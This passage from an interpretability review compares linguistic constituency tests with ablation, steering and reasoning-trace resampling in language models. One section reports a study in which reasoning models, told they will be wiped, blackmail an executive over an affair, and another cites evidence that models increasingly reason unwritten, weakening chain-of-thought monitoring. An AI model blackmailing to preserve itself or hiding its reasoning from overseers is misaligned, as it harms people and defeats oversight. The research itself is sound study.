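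Singhvi and colleagues compared pairs of tokens that were equally far apart in the sentence, and checked whether pairs with fewer dependency links between them interacted more. In GPT-2 they did, but the correlations were only between −0.05 and −0.09. The paper calls this a strong correlation, although syntactic distance accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks of the interactions. In BERT some correlations were positive and others negative. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, used passages of up to 50 tokens instead of 20 and reached the opposite conclusion, that interactions followed syntax more closely in BERT than in GPT-2. Because the effect is so small and the two versions disagree about which model shows it more, it would be unwise to rely on it much.

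The results for fixed expressions are more convincing. *Close call* is an idiom in which neither word has its usual meaning. *Near miss* is also a set phrase, but it means an event that was nearly a miss. Tokens in both kinds of expression interacted more than the average pair, and those in idioms interacted most. Since the words in both kinds often occur together, familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference between them. This partly answers the objection to the word-deletion experiments that models may only be picking out familiar chunks.

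But a unit identified this way may not be a constituent. *Put off* also has a meaning that neither word has alone, so its words would probably interact strongly, but it fails most of the linguistic tests. The result may also depend on how researchers measure interaction. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained models to recognise artificial languages with known rules. Some interaction measures recovered the rules, but only in certain configurations.

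### A circle that cannot be split

The same question arises for directions inside an activation. If two directions always work together, treating each as a unit is a mistake. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature with several dimensions is really a combination of simpler ones. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift of the axes, it divides into parts *a* and *b* that meet either of these conditions:

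- The parts are independent, so that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*). Latitude and longitude might be like this, since knowing one would then say nothing about the other.
- The parts are never active together. Breeds of dog might be like this, with a separate direction for each breed.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, the feature is irreducible.

Their main example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. On a perfect circle with Monday at 0°, each day is 360/7 ≈ 51.4° after the previous one, so Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). Knowing the first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second. This is true however the axes are rotated, so the coordinates are not independent.

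Replacing only Monday's first coordinate with Thursday's gives (−0.90, 0), which is inside the circle and exactly halfway between the directions of Thursday and Friday. Replacing both coordinates gives Thursday. The pair therefore works as a replaceable unit, but a single coordinate doesn't.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes to meeting either condition. One score is the smallest amount of information that the two coordinates share across all rotations. The other is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. They applied these scores to 1,000 clusters of sparse autoencoder directions from GPT-2. The clusters for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Few of the other high-ranking clusters had an obvious meaning, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

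They then tested whether models use the circle, with 49 prompts such as *Two days from Monday is*. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the point on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average, in case the rest held a second copy of the day. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire activation. When they moved the point to places that no weekday occupies, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 prompts correctly, so a model can have an irreducible feature without being able to use it for this task.

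Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of irreducibility is statistical and doesn't refer to interventions. A later layer might score each day by a weighted sum of the two coordinates. Editing both coordinates would then change each score by exactly the sum of the changes from editing each one alone, so the interaction would be zero even though the coordinates always vary together. Irreducibility alone therefore doesn't show that the two coordinates interact in the model's computation, and the evidence that the model uses the circle comes from the edits.

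### Two vectors in one slot

Tensor product representations make it clear what sharing a slot would mean for words. In the earlier toy example, *cats* was (3, 1), *dogs* was (1, 2) and "subject" was (1, 1). Putting both animals in the subject role gives:

(*cats* + *dogs*) ⊗ subject = [4, 4, 3, 3]

Averaging within each pair of numbers recovers (4, 3), the sum of the two animals' vectors. The slot can therefore hold both. But (4, 3) could also be the vector for a single third animal, so only the model's behaviour can show whether the model acts on both *cats* and *dogs*.

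Most experiments of this kind use steering vectors, which researchers add to an activation to push the model towards some behaviour. One common recipe takes pairs of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the differences between their activations. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) gives the standard way to combine two such vectors:

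new activation = old activation + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂

Each α sets the strength of its vector. Addition gives the same result in either order, so this method can't represent a combination in which order matters.

In *PERSONA* (2026), adding both an "inventive" and a "nervous" vector raised the model's inventiveness score from 63.3 to 87.9 and its nervousness score from 13.0 to 44.8. Each vector alone had reached 88.4 and 45.6 on its own trait, so combining them weakened each effect only slightly. Their side effects on carelessness were additive. The carelessness score was 2.8 with no vector, 3.5 with the inventive vector, 10.5 with the nervous one and 11.2 with both. If each added vector counts as a part, the interaction is 11.2 − 3.5 − 10.5 + 2.8 = 0, as expected for two separate units.

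However, the experimenters had chosen two almost perpendicular vectors, and other sums have worked less well. According to *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues found in 2024 that adding several vectors for abstract safety-related concepts largely failed because the behaviours interfered with one another. Later, researchers successfully combined two instructions by adding each vector at a different layer, which is closer to a joint edit, but they tested this on only one model and a small set of prompts.

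Simple geometry can cause such failures. Let *v*₁ be (1, 0) and *v*₂ be (−0.6, 0.8), which point partly in opposite directions. Their sum, (0.4, 0.8), extends only 0.4 along each of them instead of 1. One remedy, among four methods that *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares, is to remove from *v*₂ its component along *v*₁. This leaves (0, 0.8) and makes the sum (1, 0.8), which extends the full distance along *v*₁ but only 0.04 along the original *v*₂. The paper also tests averaging, which would halve the effect of even two perpendicular vectors unless the experimenter raised their strength.

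A failed sum is therefore weak evidence against either candidate. In the English coordination test, a failure was informative because almost every real constituent passed in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. A successful sum doesn't show that the candidates belong to the same category, because one can add any two vectors of the same dimension, whereas English coordination normally requires phrases of the same type.

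*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) checks more directly whether a model acts on both candidates. It has the model choose among four answers, with one that fits both concepts, one for each concept alone, and a neutral one. A conceptor represents a concept by several directions, and the AND operation keeps only the directions that both concepts share, whereas the English word *and* keeps both phrases whole. The probability of the "both" answer reached 0.32 for political leaning and sentiment, which share few directions, and 0.34 for views on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, which overlap more. Choosing at random would give 0.25, so the model acted on both concepts only somewhat more often than chance.

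### Ablation as the omission test

Ablation, the counterpart of omission, can replace the activation of a part of the model with zero, its average value, or its value from an unrelated text (resample ablation).

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses ablation to look for units shared among the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, the experimenters compared activations at the end of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of residual stream units that differed most (768 out of 76,800 in GPT2-XL). When they repeated the selection on the other half of the sentences, 63% to 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the phenomenon, compared with the 1% expected from random selection.

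They then set the selected numbers to zero. Accuracy on the same phenomenon fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 when they zeroed a random 1% of numbers. So the selected numbers affect the models' judgements, though the drop ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek.

The paper's title refers to how much these selections overlap for different kinds of agreement:

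| Agreement | With the same kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun (*these doors*) | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
| Subject and verb (*the doors are*) | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent (*the girl saw herself*) | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Other traditional categories, such as quantifiers, showed hardly any overlap among their members. Agreement therefore looks like a category that the models use for several rules, much as English grammar uses the noun phrase. The category also extends partly across languages. In Gemma, the numbers selected for agreement in Russian overlapped with the English ones by 10.0% on average, and those for Chinese by 2.2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more of the numbers for subject–verb agreement (a correlation of 0.46).

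Some of the overlap may not be due to agreement. In one control, the experimenters replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the sentences grammatical. The numbers that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement numbers by 13.3%, only slightly less than the 15.3% in the last row of the table.

A more serious gap is that the ablations tested each phenomenon only by removing its own numbers. Showing that *these doors* and *the doors are* depend on the same mechanism would require removing the numbers selected for one and measuring the damage to the other. The overlaps make such damage likely but don't establish it, and the paper describes its analyses as primarily correlational.

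### Self-repair

The small loss in DeepSeek might mean that the selected numbers matter little there. But ablating an important part can also have little effect, because later components may compensate for it, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect, meaning how much its output raised the logit of the model's answer (its raw score before conversion to a probability) without passing through later layers. They then measured how far the logit fell when they ablated the layer. They expected it to fall by at least as much as the direct effect, since later layers would also lose the ablated layer's output. For most layers and prompts, it fell by less. In one example, after they ablated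 the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more, and some later MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

This was surprising because the model had developed backups despite being trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would encourage backups to form.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text and measured the repair as:

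self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit. Removing it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

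Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm and requires no change in any later head or MLP. Before the model computes the logits, LayerNorm divides the final activation by a number proportional to the activation's size. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the divisor shrinks too, which enlarges what remains. If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the smaller divisor multiplies the remainder by 1.02, the new logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair.

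#### Finding backups by joint removal

The best-documented backup heads come from the task with Mary and John in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads copy the right name to the output. Gong and colleagues measured a margin of 2.57 between the logits of the right and wrong names in the intact model. Removing the three heads lowered the margin only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their combined direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups lowered the margin 1.9 times as much as the two separate removals combined, so the interaction between the groups is negative.

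To confirm that the backups caused the repair, the experimenters removed the three main heads and held the eight backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by another 0.57.

In the intact model, a backup that contributes nothing until the main part fails can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the researcher knows each part's activation, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of ablating it alone. Their method therefore ablates each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and looks for heads whose ablation has a larger effect when the main heads are gone. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss caused similar damage, the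 figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular.

Neuroscientists have used the same reasoning on brains. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were waiting to make a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced it in both halves, its activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each half could restore the other, which silencing only one half couldn't have established.

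#### Backups or counterweights

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the same task to a change in two heads that normally lower the score of the name the three main heads promote. Removing the main heads leaves these two with less to suppress. This part of the repair doesn't need a "backup" component that switches on when another fails.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they varied its strength λ. At 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite verdict.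 They propose that the contribution of a later component follows a straight line:

contribution = *c* + γλ

If *c* = 1 and γ = −2, the component contributes −1 when the signal is normal and 1 when the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both cases and was already opposing the main neurons before the ablation, even though afterward it appears to have switched on as a backup. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. A true backup's contribution would stay flat as the signal weakened, then rise.

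Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 typically predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ to within 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, although other smooth curves might fit as well. The components were chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

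The backup heads in the Mary and John task fit this account fairly well. They already contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so as a group they were not dormant, and their contribution rose gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same task. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all seven acted as counterweights.

If this account is right, self-repair is less of a problem for the search for units. A researcher who knows γ can predict how much of a loss each later component will offset. Ahmad and colleagues estimated the relative size of γ from the model's parameters alone, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

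In their experiments on the three models with two main neurons, weakening both neurons changed the later components more than weakening either one. When the changes were small, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects, because when only one neuron is weakened, the other still carries part of the signal. So the two neurons don't count as separate units by this measure, even though each is a separate number in the network.

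### Comparison with obligatory phrases

Self-repair and obligatory phrases can both make a real unit fail an omission test, but for opposite reasons. Deleting *the customers* after *put off* does too much damage because it makes the whole sentence ungrammatical, whereas ablating a head does too little if later components compensate for it. Self-repair more closely resembles *more than drunks would the customers*, where a listener can recover the missing *put off* from earlier in the sentence.

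Models have something like obligatory phrases too. Training adapts later layers to the input they usually receive, so ablation can leave them with input they can't process well. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. The loss then includes damage to other computations and overstates what the removed part contributed.

When a phrase is obligatory, linguists can replace it with a pronoun such as *them* instead of deleting it. Average and resample ablation similarly replace an activation with an ordinary value that carries little information about the current input. Zero is often a less ordinary value. On the tokens where one attention head in Pythia-160M mattered most, zero ablation always shrank the LayerNorm divisor, while resample ablation shrank it 91% of the time.

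A better replacement doesn't prevent self-repair, however. To prevent it, the researcher has to hold the later components at their normal outputs or remove the suspected backups as well. If the model still performs the task just as well, the failed omission test is much stronger evidence that the candidate played no part in the task.

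## Tests on steps of a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is text, so tests from linguistics seem to suit it better than they suit activations. Its parts come in a fixed order, and a researcher can delete or replace one and still have text that the model can process as usual, whereas an edited activation can be unnatural.

The researcher then lets the model continue from the changed text and records the final answer. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so a single continuation shows little, and a test has to compare two distributions of answers.

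### Where one step ends

Candidate units in a reasoning trace include a token, a sentence, a paragraph-like step, and an episode, which is a longer stretch with one purpose such as planning or checking. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose sentences in *Thought Anchors*. They argue that a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several pieces of reasoning. Their traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, or about 29 tokens per sentence.

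In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split traces at blank lines instead. Each trace had dozens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred, when the model answered without an extended reasoning phase, and hundreds to more than a thousand when it used one. They also cite a 2025 study by Ming Li and colleagues that sorts steps into episodes, using Alan Schoenfeld's theory of how people solve mathematical problems.

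Du and colleagues also find boundaries from the model's behaviour instead of the layout of the text. At each step, they estimate the probability that the model will end with the answer it originally gave. They assume that this probability stays level between jumps, and they use an algorithm to locate the jumps. They use the jumps to identify important steps, but the level stretches between them also divide the trace into parts. A level stretch may contain more than one unit, though. A long calculation with many parts would be level throughout if its outcome was never in doubt.

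Bogdan and colleagues found boundaries of another kind in the model's attention. Some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The sentences these heads concentrated on divided the trace into chunks. Sentences 13–19 set up a conversion to decimal, sentences 20–33 carried it out and reached 419,430, and sentences 34–41 used that number to get the answer, 19. A teacher might divide the solution the same way. But this is one trace, the experimenters interpreted it themselves, and a sentence's position also affects how much attention it gets.

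### Truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits that later experiments reused:

- Truncation: cut the trace off and make the model answer at once.
- Inserted mistakes: replace a step with a wrong one and let the model continue.
- Paraphrase: reword the beginning of the trace and let the model continue.
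- Filler text: replace part of the trace with something meaningless, such as dots.

Paraphrase resembles linguistic substitution, except that the meaning is supposed to stay the same. Lanham and colleagues found that, for most tasks, the model reached its original answer more often as they reworded more of the trace. If the exact wording had held a hidden code, rewording half of the trace would have destroyed it, and the model would have had to start its reasoning again. The reworded text evidently still conveyed the original reasoning, so if a step is a unit, the unit is the step's meaning and not its particular tokens.

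Truncation and filler text show how much of the trace the model needed. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) describes the filler test for a trace of *N* steps. The experimenters make *N* versions of the trace, each with everything after a different step replaced by "(...)". If the model still gives its original answer when everything after step 5 is replaced, they conclude that it didn't need the later steps.

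How often an inserted mistake changes the answer depends on how the model organised its reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) compared several formats and found that mistakes changed the answer most often when the model split the question into smaller questions and answered each one separately. A sub-answer in that format behaves more like a unit, since changing it more often changes the final answer.

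Truncation can understate the importance of early sentences. Suppose a model always writes the decisive calculation near the end. If the experimenter forces an answer before then, the model fails, so the early sentence that led to the calculation looks useless. When Bogdan and colleagues forced 100 answers after each sentence, calculations shifted the answers most, but a different test gave a different ranking.

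### Resampling a sentence

In the alternative test, the model finishes its reasoning every time. To test a sentence *S*, Bogdan and colleagues:

1. cut the trace just before *S*;
2. let the model write 100 continuations, each of which begins with some replacement sentence *T*;
3. discard the continuations in which *T* means much the same as *S*;
4. let the model write another 100 continuations with *S* in place;
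5. compare the final answers in the two sets.

For the third step, a separate model turns each sentence into a vector. Two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, is below 0.8. The measure is:

importance of *S* = *D*[*p*(answer | *S* replaced by a different *T*) ‖ *p*(answer | *S* kept)]

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all possible answers, where *p* is the first distribution and *q* is the second.

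The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 100 continuations without *S*, 60 begin by restating it.

| Continuations (invented numbers) | Answer is 19 | Answer is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with *S* kept | 80% | 20% |
| 40 in which *T* differs from *S* | 25% | 75% |
| All 100 without *S*, including the 60 that restate it | 58% | 42% |

With logarithms to base 2, the importance of *S* is 0.25 × log(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 × log(0.75/0.20) ≈ 1.01. Without the third step, it would be 0.18, because most of the continuations in the comparison would still contain a paraphrase of *S*.

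Resampling is closer to omission than to substitution, since the experimenter doesn't choose what fills the gap. Like average or resample ablation, it replaces the missing part with something ordinary. But a high importance score only shows that deleting the sentence makes a difference. The sentence could matter because of one clause in it, or only together with the next sentence, so the score alone doesn't show that the experimenter divided the trace in the right places.

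### Which sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues studied R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten mathematical problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect trace for each. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, including those that reconsider an earlier step, had more effect on the answer than sentences that recall a fact or calculate. Calculations were the most common type, making up 32.7% of sentences. A smaller model based on Llama gave similar results on the same problems.

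The binary-digit problem shows why calculations score low here but high under forced answers. The model started by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first digit, 6, is 110 in binary and needs only three. The model's chance of ending with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it decided to convert the number to decimal. After that decision, the calculations were almost certain to follow. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal its importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

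Du and colleagues object to the divergence as a measure because it has no direction. A step can score highly by moving probability from one irrelevant wrong answer to another. They prefer the step's advantage:

advantage = *P*(original answer | trace up to and including the step) − *P*(original answer | trace before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that look equally important. The probability of its eventual answer did not change after it wrote *maybe I made an error in the problem setup*, but rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42, after it later wrote *maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A*.

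They applied this measure to 1,800 answers from each of three small Qwen3 models, with 50 continuations per step, and to a smaller set from one of these models in its extended reasoning mode. For the smallest model without that mode, only about 2% of steps had an advantage reliably larger than 0.1 in either direction. Language models that read the traces were bad at finding those steps, and the best one scored about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the estimates allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on traces with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on traces with right ones. Readers of a reasoning trace seem to have much less to go on than a linguist, who can usually guess that *the customers* is a phrase before running any test.

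The two studies' findings match on doubt but differ on calculation. In correct answers from the Qwen3 model in its reasoning mode, calculation was one of the types of step that were most often important. The studies used different measures, models and ways of dividing the traces, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different findings on calculation.

A step can also be necessary and have zero advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from any point in the trace. A step that works out part of the expression is logically necessary, but the model would have written something equivalent anyway. They consider zero the correct score, because the step doesn't change the likely outcome. That is reasonable if the goal is to find turning points. For someone looking for units, however, a low score is weak evidence, because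 necessary and useless steps can both score zero. Bogdan and colleagues use a filter meant to separate these cases, but if the model nearly always restates the step, few continuations are left to compare. They warn that the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about ten.

### Deleted steps that return

The filter also misses cases where the model restates the deleted sentence later, because it checks only the sentence immediately after the cut. Suppose a trace contains *17 × 6 = 102* and ends with the answer 107. After the experimenter deletes the equation, the model might write *Let me set this out carefully*, which passes the filter, and then *17 × 6 = 102*. The answer is still 107, so the deleted sentence seems unimportant, even though the model relied on the product both times. This resembles self-repair in activations, but the repair is visible in the text.

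In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how hard it is to remove a step from a reasoning trace. They delete a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the closest match to the deleted sentence. If the match is close enough, they cut the trace there and resample. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds until its content stops reappearing. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere.

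In their main experiment, the model acts as a company's email assistant. The emails show that an executive plans to wipe the assistant at 5 pm and is having an affair. The experimenters collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Under the original measure, all types of sentence looked about equally important. Under the stricter one, sentences that form a plan, such as a proposal to threaten the executive with exposure, stood out as more important. Sentences like *My primary goal is survival* had almost no effect, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003, and disappeared after one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences justify a decision more than they cause it.

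The low score for survival sentences is informative because they were easy to remove and removing them made no difference, so they failed a fairly strict omission test. The high score for plans is less informative because a trace that never mentions a plan to threaten anyone will rarely end in a threat, almost by definition. The experimenters kept only the continuations in which the plan never returned, so they also selected those in which the model had gone in a different direction for other reasons.

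### Replacements that the model would not write

Earlier experiments often used sentences that a person or another model had written. Macar and colleagues compared these with replacements from the model itself. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Some were handwritten, some came from another model's trace, and some came from the same model's trace in another context. For the rest, they had the model continue many times from the insertion point and picked a continuation with the intended meaning.

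In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, the first three kinds had average effects near zero on the model's final action. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. The table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on the text immediately after them.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
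|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Same model, same context | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

A sentence inserted from outside often doesn't connect with what comes before it. In one trace, the model had written that only the executive could start the wipe. The experimenters inserted *Actually, I'm not sure about this*, and the model went on discussing the executive's keycard without addressing it. In another, the model had just written that someone else might have the passcode. The model itself continued with *However, that's speculative* and then dropped the idea.

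A language model computes its activations from the text, so a sentence inserted at a given point has the same effect whoever wrote it. The model's own sentences may be more specific as well as more natural, so a fair test of naturalness would need pairs of sentences that make exactly the same point.

The pattern changed in mathematics, where handwritten sentences were the least likely to be ignored and the model's own sentences were the most likely, although the model's own had a slightly larger average effect on a five-point scale. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. *Check the sign* makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation, much as *it* can replace almost any singular noun phrase.

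### Moving steps between traces

Two rows of the table involve moving single sentences from one trace to another, mostly with weak results. Moving a longer stretch works better. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint was effective and, for each, a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first sentence of the trace, the first two sentences, and so on into a prompt with the question but no hint, and generated 100 continuations each time.

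The share of hinted answers rose as they copied more of the trace, usually without a jump at any one sentence. A rise is unsurprising, since an argument for B leads to B with or without a hint behind it, but a gradual rise suggests that no single sentence carries the hint's influence. If there is a unit here, it is larger than a sentence and may not have clear edges. One sign is that the word *Wait* appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, so part of the influence consisted of doubts that the model didn't write.

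A related experiment by Du and colleagues seems to show the opposite. They gave the smallest Qwen3 model 100 descriptions of moral disputes, with or without a cue about who was in the wrong. At least one step was important in 58% of traces without the cue, but in only 15% with it. However, Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt while they resampled, whereas Macar and colleagues removed theirs. As with the backup heads, either the cue or the sentences in the trace may be enough to produce the answer. If the prompt already determines the answer, changing a sentence makes no difference, but changing the same sentence can shift the answer once the cue is gone.

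A sentence would be a more convincing unit if it had the same effect in many traces. Macar and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B as it decided whether to interview job applicants. For each of eight résumés, they sorted the sentences from thousands of traces into 32 clusters and measured how each cluster changed the rate of favourable decisions. Remarks that the question is only whether to interview the candidate formed one of the five most favourable clusters for every résumé, raising the rate by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Other sentences had less consistent effects. *The candidate is John Smith*, for example, lowered the rate for some résumés and raised it for others, so its effect depends on the trace around it.

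### A possible coordination test

A counterpart to coordination would use two sub-derivations that don't depend on each other, followed by a step that combines their results. If both are units, the model should reach the same answer whichever comes first:

*p*(answer | A, then B) ≈ *p*(answer | B, then A)

One of the problems that Bogdan and colleagues used would suit a reordering test well. The task is to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In one trace, the model counted 187 fours, then 98 eights, and answered 89. It had missed one 4 in the units place, and the right answer is 90. An experimenter could put the count of eights before the count of fours and see whether the answer is still 89.

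Changing the order isn't enough, because the model might work out the answer without using either count. The experimenter should also correct the first count to 188, and the answer should then become 90 in both orders. A useful control is a pair in which one part depends on the other, such as converting 66666 to decimal and counting its binary digits. Reversing those should cause trouble. Traces in which the model itself produced each order would also be better than cut-and-pasted ones, since a moved passage may begin with a phrase like *now for the 8s* that no longer fits.

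Neither Bogdan and colleagues nor Macar and colleagues ran such a test. The closest they came was to check whether one sentence depends on another. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a given sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed at each later sentence. If the two counts are separate, blocking attention to the count of fours should hardly affect the count of eights. The results of this check correlated positively with the effects of resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Blocking attention also gives the model a kind of input that was absent from its training.

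### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Even a trace that passed all these tests might not divide into the same steps as the computation behind it. Suppose an experimenter deletes a step, keeps the model from writing it again, and still gets the same answer. The model may never have used the step, or it may have worked out the same result in its activations without writing it. The text and the answer would look the same in both cases.

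Deleting a sentence removes both its meaning and the activations at its tokens. Later tokens could have used information in those activations, even information unrelated to the words. Replacing the sentence with filler text partly separates these two effects, since it removes the content but leaves tokens at which the model can compute.

Several recent sources suggest that unwritten reasoning is becoming more common. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without a written trace, and that some changes in architecture have a similar effect. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*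 (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening.

The text of a reasoning trace is still relevant to the model's computation. Macar and colleagues argue that a model has to write down intermediate results when a problem needs more computation than it can do in one pass through its layers, and that the text is then more likely to correspond to the computation. Bogdan and colleagues switched off 512 of a model's 1,920 attention heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they chose the heads that concentrate most on particular sentences, and to 37% when they chose other heads from the same layers. The model therefore seems to make some use of individual sentences, although removing a quarter of its heads is a crude test.

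How closely the text of a trace matches the model's computation probably depends on the problem and the model. The sentence that redirected the work on the binary-digit problem came from a 14-billion-parameter model released in early 2025. A stronger model might convert 66666 without writing anything. Resampling its trace would then reveal no important step, even though the model had still done the conversion.

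## Where the analogy fails for distributed representations

The five words of *Bill gave you these today* form 15 strings of adjacent words, and a linguist can test every one. An activation has no such finite list of candidates, because infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to it. In the earlier toy example, the activation for *dogs jump* was [2.6, 1.5], which is the sum of the two word vectors but also of [1.6, 1.0] and [1.0, 0.5]. A researcher therefore needs a reason beyond the activation itself to prefer one pair.

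### Features that depend on the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders are trained to find a division that uses few dictionary entries. Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would converge on the model's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

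A procedure called stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by adding an entry from a larger dictionary and measuring how well the result rebuilds GPT-2's activations. If the error falls, the smaller dictionary lacked that information; if it rises, the smaller dictionary already had the information and the sum now counts it twice. In one dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half that size, including one that responded to the phrase *make sure*. Adding the unmatched entries improved the reconstruction on average, and did so again at each doubling up to 12,288 entries.

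Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionary entries are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the dictionary itself. This meta-autoencoder learned to approximate each of the dictionary's 49,152 directions using about four of its own 2,304 entries. It built the direction for Albert Einstein from entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of these pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes one direction from another is missing. The pieces also come from a dictionary whose size the researchers chose, so there is no more reason to consider them atomic than the original entries.

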